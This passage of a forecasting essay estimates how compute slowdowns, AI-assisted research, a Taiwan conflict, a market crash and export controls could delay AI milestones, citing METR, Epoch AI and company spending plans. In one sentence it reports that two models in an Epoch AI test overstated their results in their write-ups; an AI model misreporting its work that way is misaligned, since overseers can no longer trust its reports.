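| 4x | Recent growth at OpenAI | 4 months | 23 months |
| 2.5x | Recent growth in the world's new capacity | 6 months | 35 months |
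| 2x | Half the recent growth rate | 8 months | 46 months |
| 1.7x | The IEA's electricity projection | 10 months | 5 years |
| 1.3x | Flat spending on ever-cheaper chips | 21 months | 10 years |

The last row assumes flat spending and uses Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more AI computing each year. Growth would fall from the first row's rate to the second's if the leading companies used up their headroom while the chip industry kept growing, which would cause a delay of one year. Flat spending would cause a delay of more than eight years, so the delay depends mostly on how far growth falls.

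A slowdown that starts later does less harm to any given milestone. If r doublings remain when it starts, d is the doubling time until then, and k is the fraction of the old growth rate that survives, then

delay = r × d × (1/k − 1)

When growth halves, k is ½ and the delay equals r × d, the time the remaining progress would have taken without the slowdown. The next table assumes that computing power grows at its recent rate until the end of 2027 and half as fast afterwards.

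| Task length at 80% success | No slowdown | Half growth from 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | July 2027 | July 2027 | None |
| One month (167 hours) | March 2028 | June 2028 | 3 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | May 2029 | November 2030 | 18 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Early 2033 | 31 months |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. It also delays each milestone more at 80% reliability than at 50%, because the 80% horizon is always shorter and so reaches the milestone later.

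A slowdown in 2028 would affect forecasts of AI within eight years more than forecasts of AI within two. If an Automated Coder arrives at the end of 2027, as Kokotajlo expected in August 2026, the slowdown would come too late to delay it. Lifland's August median was January 2030, which leaves two years for a slowdown to cause a delay. But the AI Futures Model already includes slower growth in computing power, so only a slowdown worse than it assumes should move his date.

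### The projection from OpenAI's plan

Whitfill and colleagues based their slowdown on OpenAI's actual plans instead of a round number like one half. They reconstructed the company's research computing for 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years they used OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate. Under the forecast, computing power grows at about its old rate until 2028, when growth slows. The forecast ends in 2030, so they held growth at the 2029–2030 rate after that.

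On this path, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend in computing power continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays are much longer than those in the table above because the time horizon in the paper doubles only every seven months, which leaves far more doublings to go in 2028. The slowdown also adds more time to each doubling than it would at a faster normal pace. With a four-month doubling time, it would add four-sevenths as much.

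The faster doubling doesn't fit the model well, however. For computing power alone to explain it, growth in computing power would have had to rise from fourfold to about elevenfold a year. It didn't, so something else has also sped up progress.

### How far to trust the model

Two families of models from 2024 are weak evidence for a forecast about 2033. Both came out before companies put large amounts of computing power into reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues' results also leave the rate of algorithmic progress uncertain. Their best estimate is that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, close to earlier estimates, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

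The flattening at the top of the line could be an artefact or a sign of diminishing returns to computing power. Whitfill and colleagues tested the second possibility by letting γ fall as computing power grows. The curve fitted slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. If returns are diminishing, the main projections are too optimistic. But two families are too few to establish this, and a small change in the curve's shape has a large effect once computing power has grown by several more orders of magnitude.

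The assumption most likely to fail is that researchers' labour doesn't limit algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues relax it in an appendix, weighting research inputs at about two-thirds labour and one-third computing power. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while growth in computing power halved, horizon growth would fall by 45% instead of 50%, and the horizon would take 42 months instead of 46 to rise from 3 to 167 hours. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly. AI that did researchers' work could multiply much faster, but the model excludes a software-only singularity by assumption.

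It also assumes that research keeps a steady share of a company's chips, which are also needed to serve customers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in 2025 that the company often delayed products or held back features for lack of computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*. If demand for its products grows faster than its data centres, OpenAI will have to give up revenue or cut research's share of the chips. It could also protect research by raising prices.

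Finally, one company's budget doesn't determine how fast the best AI improves. Anthropic's computing budget has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so Anthropic could keep progress going for a while if OpenAI slowed down. Limits on the world's supply of chips, memory or electricity are harder to escape because they affect every company at once.

### Larger budgets, but when?

OpenAI has raised its spending plans substantially since Whitfill and colleagues made their projection. In September 2025 it expected to spend about $350 billion on rented servers by 2030, plus $100 billion on reserve capacity. In early 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* put the cost of training and running models through 2030 at $665 billion. In July, Quartz (2026) reported about $750 billion. A company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion, according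 to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

| Plan | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $350 billion, plus $100 billion in reserve | Rented servers |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Computing |
| Early 2026 | $665 billion | Training and running models |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Computing infrastructure |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Computing and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |

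The plan has roughly doubled, although Stan warns that some of the increase may come from these changing categories. The often-quoted figure of $1.4 trillion doesn't belong in the table, since Fortune (2025) described it as commitments over eight years.

If OpenAI's budget were twice as large in every year, its computing power would still grow at the same rate, and in the model the speed of progress depends on that rate. The larger budget would shorten the delay by giving OpenAI a one-time lead of one doubling of computing power, which is worth a year when computing power is doubling annually. On this reading, the date for month-long tasks at 50% reliability would move from 2033 to about 2032.

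The delay would shrink more if the extra money came mainly after 2028, when growth was due to slow. OpenAI's early-2026 plan put training spending at $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. OODA Loop's *An inside look at OpenAI and Anthropic's finances ahead of their IPOs* lists $121 billion for research computing in 2028. Spending would then rise slightly in 2029 and fall below $100 billion in 2030, according to Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030* (which prints "million", an obvious error). These amounts add up to about $440 billion, which matches The Decoder's total for training through 2030, so they probably describe one plan.

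Under that plan, research spending would nearly double each year until 2028 and then stop growing. If a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, research computing would grow about 2.5-fold a year at first, about 1.3-fold in 2029 and hardly at all in 2030, which is a much worse slowdown than a halving.

The July presentation included about $190 billion more spending than the early-2026 plan. If all of it went to research in 2029 and 2030, which is a generous assumption, research spending could rise about 40% a year after 2028, and research computing could grow about 1.8-fold a year. In the model, time horizons would still grow a little less than half as fast as when computing power quadruples each year. If OpenAI spends the extra money sooner, or on serving customers, the slowdown after 2028 will be sharper.

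Some of the spending appears to be coming sooner. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, Reuters reports, compared with $25 billion and $57 billion in its early-2026 plan. The two-year total has hardly changed. Stronger revenue would let the company raise its 2029 budget, as it has done repeatedly, but turning that money into working chips depends on memory factories, power connections and construction that suppliers will have to begin by about 2027.

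## Whether AI-assisted research could make up for a slowdown

If computing power grows more slowly, AI companies can try to compensate by having AI do more of the work of finding better algorithms. How much this helps depends on whether AI labour can replace scarce chips. A slowdown in computing power might delay progress by only months if careful thought can replace many of the experiments that researchers now run, but it could delay progress by years if nobody can tell what works without large experiments, however many AI researchers a company has. Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a similar split in *When AI Builds AI*, between observers who expect fully automated AI research and those who see AI as one more software tool.

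### The argument for a software-only singularity

AI progress could in principle keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems that do research. If an algorithm halves the computation each system needs, twice as many can look for the next improvement.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

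dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

As before, A is the efficiency of algorithms and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. L is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Once AI does the research, L equals C × A, the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI running on it. The equation becomes

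dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A shows that, with C fixed, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. This means that for progress to accelerate, doubling research effort must more than double efficiency, even as ideas get harder to find.

Progress may speed up only gradually after crossing that line. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes about 7% less time than the one before, and five doublings take 26 months. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and five take 35 months. For a forecast of 2029, this nine-month difference matters more than whether the curve eventually goes to infinity.

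AI-assisted research could speed up progress without limit only if the time needed to develop each new model shrank toward zero. Developers still have to train and test every model, which takes time, so the acceleration would stop well before then.

### The bottleneck reply

Jones's equation leaves out experiments. A common way to include them is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is research effort, E is computing power for experiments and ρ sets how easily labour and experiments replace each other. Suppose AI multiplies labour by 100 while experiments stay at their old level. If the two are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), research effort rises about 50-fold. If ρ is close to zero, it rises tenfold. If ρ is −1, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour would take it past that.

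Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, describes their findings as inconclusive. Randomly varying how much labour and computing power teams receive would be a better test, but it would be expensive.

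AI systems that do research need chips too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a chip shortage, a company would have to choose between running more AI systems to do research and running more experiments.

Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. If every improvement depended on increasing scale, better algorithms would stop helping as soon as training computation stopped growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. In a shortage, they would presumably look for algorithms that help without more computation, though nobody knows how many there are to find.

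AI may also speed up only part of the work. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double the software's speed. Such gains could produce a spurt of progress that ends when the parts AI can't speed up become the bottleneck.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the dispute to three numbers. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

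They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. If capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the last term is about 6.5, meaning that ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

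Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if AI had made the company's staff four times as productive between the two releases, which is very likely an overestimate according to the paper, their productivity would have risen only about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16). On these figures, the loop of AI speeding up AI research isn't yet self-sustaining.

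However, the result depends heavily on the first number. The paper also lists an estimate that overall algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% already reached. The paper describes its calibration as very rough. In METR's note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming.

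Even below the threshold, AI speeds up research and can soften a slowdown, but the acceleration eventually stops unless companies keep adding people or chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's researchers worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training computation, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and code output, and held about 15 interviews.

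METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, but METR included newer models that the company hadn't released. Overall, METR estimates that the rate of progress has doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

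METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. Anthropic was still adding computing power quickly, but the rate of growth hadn't increased. METR estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though it was uncertain, and it thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about 0.7, which produces the 1.7x speed-up that the AI Futures Project uses.

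METR saw no evidence that a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training, experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its final view.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the roughly 100-page report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement, and METR's own staff disagreed about parts of it.

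### Faster workers and faster progress

METR's claim is about Anthropic's total progress, which is much harder to speed up than individual work. A researcher who writes code in half the time still has to wait for the training run to finish. Some of the time saved may also go to experiments that weren't worth running before. Test scores for new models reflect the speedup that remains after these losses.

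In informal Slack polls in October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. By Kwa's rule of thumb, if all staff were 12 times as productive, progress would be 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55). That is above the top of METR's range, so probably either the staff were exaggerating or other bottlenecks slowed progress more than the rule assumes.

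Code output has a similar problem. A reader of Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* pointed out that if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work were a strict bottleneck, useful code output could at most double. Code output at Anthropic rose eightfold, so either the other work is not a strict bottleneck or a lot of the new code is worth little.

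### DeepMind's steady trend and Epoch's failed inventors

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. FutureSearch notes that the model's documentation lists DeepMind's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

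Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. He may have meant only that AI helps build its successors, which is compatible with the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs ever more research effort just to keep its index rising steadily, and AI could be supplying the extra effort. In that case, DeepMind would already be using AI to prevent a slowdown, even though its progress isn't accelerating.

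In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could replace researchers at the hardest part of the job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

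An earlier test at Princeton had a similar outcome. A project called CRUX gave AI agents research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not published. Those researchers graded the agents' papers and rejected them. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the project's coauthors had recorded their predictions before the agents started.

These failures don't contradict METR's finding, because Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Humans still supplied the most important ideas. AI may be getting better at supplying them too. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This matters especially in a chip shortage, when choosing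 better experiments is the most direct way to make do with fewer.

### The newest models against the trend

Public test scores have also risen above their trend. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and the summer of 2026, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning training. Extending the 14-point trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 168. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it soon afterwards. The six-point difference equals about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

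The same scores allow a rough check of METR's result. The table compares the best public model at the start and end of each period.

| Whose best model | Period | Index score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | February 2024 to September 2025 | 126.5 to 146.9 | 13 |
| Anthropic's | September 2025 to November 2026 | 146.9 to 174 | 24 |
| Any company's | February 2024 to October 2025 | 126.5 to 150.3 | 15 |
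| Any company's | October 2025 to November 2026 | 150.3 to 174 | 22 |

Anthropic's rate rose by a factor of 1.9, the same factor METR found with private data, while the rate for the whole field rose by a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic was more than three points behind the leader in autumn 2025, so some of its acceleration probably came from catching up. These rates are imprecise because there are only two models per period, and one recent model's high score has a large effect on them.

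METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. But across the field as a whole, growth seems to have been already fast during that period. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, before nearly all of METR's baseline. The concern about a slow baseline therefore applies mainly to Anthropic.

Rising scores also can't show what caused them. Gemini 4 Argon beat the trend too, and DeepMind gave the credit to chips and organisation.

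### How much of a slowdown AI could absorb

METR's finding is a serious problem for models that tie progress to computing power alone, such as that of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. At Anthropic, the pace of progress nearly doubled even though training computation grew no faster. The model can still be right that more training makes an AI more capable, but its assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as growth in experiments allows does not hold.

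As a rough calculation, suppose that without AI's help, training computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient. Effective compute then doubles 3.8 times a year, twice from computation and 1.8 times from algorithms. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast and computation grows as before, effective compute doubles about 6.5 times a year. Computation still supplies two of those doublings, so algorithms must supply the other 4.5, which means improving about two and a half times as fast as they would without AI.

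Now suppose that growth in computing power halves, to one doubling a year. The table shows the result for different effects on algorithms.

| Effect on algorithmic progress | Overall pace (without AI's help or a slowdown = 1) | Time for two years' progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown at all | 1.7 | 2 years |
| Algorithms improve as fast as before | 1.4 | 2.4 years |
| Algorithms improve a quarter more slowly | 1.1 | 3 years |
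| Algorithms improve half as fast | 0.85 | 4 years |

If experiments are a strict bottleneck, AI's help is just about enough to keep progress at the pace it had before AI sped it up. A forecast that simply extends the 2024 trend would then change little. But a forecast of 2027 or 2028 that already relies on AI's acceleration would be far too early, because the remaining work would take twice as long. If AI labour can replace experiments, the delay is only about five months. The table leaves out any further acceleration, which would shorten every delay. If the speed-up is smaller than METR's central estimate, AI would make up for less of the slowdown.

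METR's evidence can't show which row is right, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period. Nobody has yet seen what AI-assisted researchers would achieve at a company short of chips. METR's statement about bottlenecks also covers only the year to autumn 2027, while the sharpest slowdown in OpenAI's spending plans comes after 2028.

AI can also make up for a slowdown by earning the money for more chips. The combined revenue of leading AI companies excluding Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). Revenue growth like this could prevent a slowdown caused by nervous investors, but it would help much less with a shortage of memory or electricity.

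The third row of the table, with a year's delay for every two years of remaining progress, seems a sensible working assumption for AI that codes and does AI research. The delay would probably be shorter in the first two years of a shortage, because researchers would cut their least useful experiments first. For transformative AI the delay could be longer. METR measured tasks whose results are easy to check, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI research may accelerate in such areas while broader abilities lag, for example because those abilities need data that better algorithms can't supply. A company could then keep up its progress in mathematics and programming through a chip shortage while its AI remained unable to do broader work, such as running a café.

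## Wars, market crashes and other shocks

A war, a market crash or a new export rule could cut off AI companies' chips or money within weeks. The effect on a forecast depends on how likely each shock is and how much it would slow progress.

### If Taiwan's chip factories stopped

Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026). Nvidia designs its processors in the United States but depends almost entirely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. An invasion would probably wreck the factories. A blockade could also stop production, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and chip factories need constant power.

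If a war or other shock cut the supply of new chips, those already in data centres would keep running. Developers could still train models and serve customers, but their computing power would grow more slowly. A company that quadruples its computing power every year adds three times what it already has. If only a tenth of those new chips arrived, its computing power would grow by 30% that year instead of 300%.

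As in a gradual shortage, the delay to AI depends on how well algorithms keep improving without the extra chips. If effective compute now doubles about 6.5 times a year, two of those doublings come from added computation. With only a tenth of the new chips, added computation would supply 0.4 doublings a year. The table gives the resulting delay, assuming growth returns to its old rate afterwards.

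| Length of the interruption | Algorithms improve as fast as before | Algorithms improve half as fast | Algorithms slow as much as computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1–2 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 20 months | 5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 5 years | 15 months | 3 years | 4 years |

The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a much more pessimistic projection, in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. That projection seems too pessimistic for AI, since AI companies could outbid most other buyers for the chips that Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plant still produced.

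But 20 months looks optimistic if it has to cover production volume as well as technology. Nvidia would have to buy factory time that Samsung had promised to other customers, redesign its chips for Samsung's process and accept a high share of faulty chips at first. Chipmakers would then have to build new factories to replace the lost output. A war would also hurt the economy of South Korea, where Samsung is based. Estimates in Insurance Journal (2026) put the first-year loss at 23% of GDP there, compared with 11% for China and 6.6% for the United States.

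The leading developers could try to soften such a shock by renting more of the world's working AI computing power, of which OpenAI and Anthropic had at most about a fifth at the end of 2025. Tripling their share would give them about 1.6 doublings, or nearly ten months of normal growth. Renting that much would be expensive, and governments at war might claim the chips first.

A short blockade would probably delay AI by a few months, and a war that destroyed the factories by one to three years.

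### The odds before 2030

Forecasting platforms disagree widely about Taiwan. On Metaculus, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) had drawn 886 forecasters by November 2025, while a related question about a blockade had only 90. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked about an invasion, a blockade or any attack on the main island, but only within six months. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money.

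| Platform | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack | Late November 2025 to late May 2026 | 1% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion | By 2028 | 10% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% |
| Manifold | Invasion | By the end of 2027 | 22% |
| Manifold | Invasion | Before 2030 | 37% |

At RAND's rate, the chance of any such attack over four years would be about 8%, a fifth of the Metaculus forecast for a blockade alone. The Metaculus forecasters may have expected the danger to rise steeply after 2026, or they may have been too pessimistic. The Manifold figures are probably too high as well. The essay that quotes them calls the 22% "maybe a bit high", and its author had bet on that view.

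These estimates are about a year old, and most of the news since then suggests a lower risk for 2027. American officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Anti-corruption campaigns have set back China's armed forces, and Beijing is waiting to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings a government it likes better. Hõbepappel's *Where There Is No Will* (2026) says the Chinese military hasn't yet adopted the joint training it would need for a blockade or a landing. The analyst Amanda Hsiao, in a comment collected in Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*, says the purges have in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years.

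Hõbepappel offers a less reassuring possible explanation for the purges, that Xi Jinping dismissed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang considered an immediate attack infeasible and preferred 2035 to 2027 as the target for readiness.

The risk probably rises after the election, since officials think China may consider force if the pro-independence party wins again. AI could add a motive, because Chinese leaders could try to slow the United States down if they decide it is close to a breakthrough, as Lawfare argues. Mike Gallagher, who runs the defence business of the software company Palantir, gave a similar warning in October, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美企防务主管*. He has an interest in selling defence software, but the logic is sound, and it means that war is more likely in futures where AI is advancing fastest. However, an American intelligence assessment in March judged that an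 invasion would carry a high risk of failure.

There seems to be about a 10% chance that a conflict will seriously interrupt Taiwan's chip exports by the end of 2029, with most of that risk in 2028 and 2029. Forecasts of AI in 2027 therefore hardly need adjusting for this risk.

### A collapse in AI investment

AI shares were falling when Anthropic went public on 19 November. Nvidia was about 30% below its peak after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing power, had lost about half their value, according to Financial Express' *AI bubble about to burst?*. The Nasdaq index had dropped 5.3% in October over fears of a data-centre bubble. In November it fell 5.5% in one day after the midterm elections made investors worry that data-centre construction would stall, according to Zeteo's *Anthropic’s IPO and the Danger to All of Us*.

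Investors ordered more than six times as many Anthropic shares as were available in the offering. According to Blakeley (2026), in *Heads they win. Tails you lose*, the shares were sold at $83, opened at $111.50 and fell to about $85 within two days. Blakeley expected them to keep falling, but they recovered, and Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price.

Gary Gensler, the former head of the American securities regulator, thinks AI is "already a bubble" (Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). He may be right, but bubbles can last for years, so his view is little evidence that a crash will come in 2027 or 2028 in particular.

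A fall in share prices would slow AI only if investors stopped covering losses, lenders charged more and cloud companies cancelled orders, so that chips due a year or two later never arrived. Builders would probably finish most of the data centres already under way. Existing chips would stay in use even if their owner went bankrupt, because somebody would buy them cheaply and keep running them, which would help developers with cash to spare. A crash in early 2027 would therefore reduce computing power mostly in 2028 and 2029.

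Some developers could hold out much longer than others. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering and another $26 billion in a private placement. Together, these would cover more than two and a half years of computing at its recent rate of almost $40 billion a year. The money won't last that long, because part of it went to existing shareholders and computing costs are rising, but Anthropic also has revenue. OpenAI still spends more cash than it takes in, which makes it more vulnerable.

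The companies also depend on one another. Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and other investors in the same share sale, including Google and Microsoft, are also Anthropic's suppliers and customers. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, they could all have to cut spending at once.

If a market crash kept developers' computing budgets flat for two years, their computing power would still grow about 30% a year because chips would keep getting cheaper. Growth would be about the same if a war stopped nine-tenths of new chip deliveries. By the same arithmetic, the crash would cause a delay of six to 19 months. The delay would be longer if developers cut their budgets.

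The S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen by more than 40% three times since 1970, in the slumps that began in 1973, 2000 and 2007. That is about once every 19 years, or roughly a 15% chance in any three-year period. Today's prices and debts make a crash more likely than usual, but some crashes would not cut AI budgets, especially while revenue is growing this fast. A 15–20% chance that AI spending stalls for at least a year before the end of 2029 seems about right, though this is a judgement.

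### Pandemics and depressions

Covid-19 did little to slow AI. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in mid-2020, during the first lockdowns. AI researchers can work from home, and demand for computing rose as many other people began to do so. Another pandemic of that severity would probably delay AI by a few months at most, mainly by disrupting deliveries.

A far deadlier disease could keep technicians away from chip factories and power stations for long periods. Chips already installed would run only while people could maintain the grid and the data centres, and the disruption could delay AI progress by years.

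A depression without a war or a pandemic would slow AI progress mainly by reducing investment. AI companies would sell less and find it harder to borrow, although some employers might buy more AI to save on wages. The delay would resemble that from a market crash but could last longer, because both customers and investors would cut back.

### Losing access to chips by law

Export controls can take effect faster than a war, but so far they affect Chinese developers far more than American ones. The United States had long barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that these companies could still rent time on the chips abroad, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers.

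The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, a tiny fraction of the number OpenAI uses.

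The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, since a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts using them to serve a large Chinese customer. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) advises companies to check within 90 days whether their existing operations need authorisation. A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad could therefore lose access to ones it already uses, whereas a war over Taiwan would leave American developers with the chips they have. But BIS will decide on applications case by case, so some access may continue.

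The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would fall a further six months behind for every year without access.

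Restricting chip sales to China would hardly change when the first company in the world builds AGI, because American companies lead. It might bring that date forward slightly by leaving more chips for them, or push it back if weaker Chinese competition made them less hurried. Chinese retaliation, such as withholding the rare earths that chip-making equipment needs, is a bigger concern for forecasters. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025. Companies hold stocks and can find some substitutes, so a delay of months looks more likely than one of years.

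### Ten factors and a chance of 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), is the best-known attempt to quantify the risk from shocks. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at roughly human cost or less. They list ten conditions for reaching it by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

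| Condition, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
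| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1%. The last five, which are the chances of avoiding derailment, multiply to 38%, bringing the overall estimate to 0.4%. War accounts for a large part of the derailment risk, and the paper's discussion of war focuses on Taiwan. Even with no risk of derailment, the estimate would have been only about 1%, so shocks aren't the main reason it is low.

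Critics objected that anyone who splits an event into many steps and hesitates to put any of them near 100% will end up with a low probability. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, even if every 80% looks generous. Some steps can also substitute for one another, since better algorithms reduce the need for chips. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that a sum of five random quantities exceeds its average by requiring each quantity to exceed its own average.

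Another critic pointed out that the list includes disasters but no events that could put AGI back on schedule, such as an international race or an investment boom. If three such events each had a 5% chance of doing this, the overall chance would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. The 5% is arbitrary, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that they hadn't explicitly allowed for such events and that doing so would give much higher numbers.

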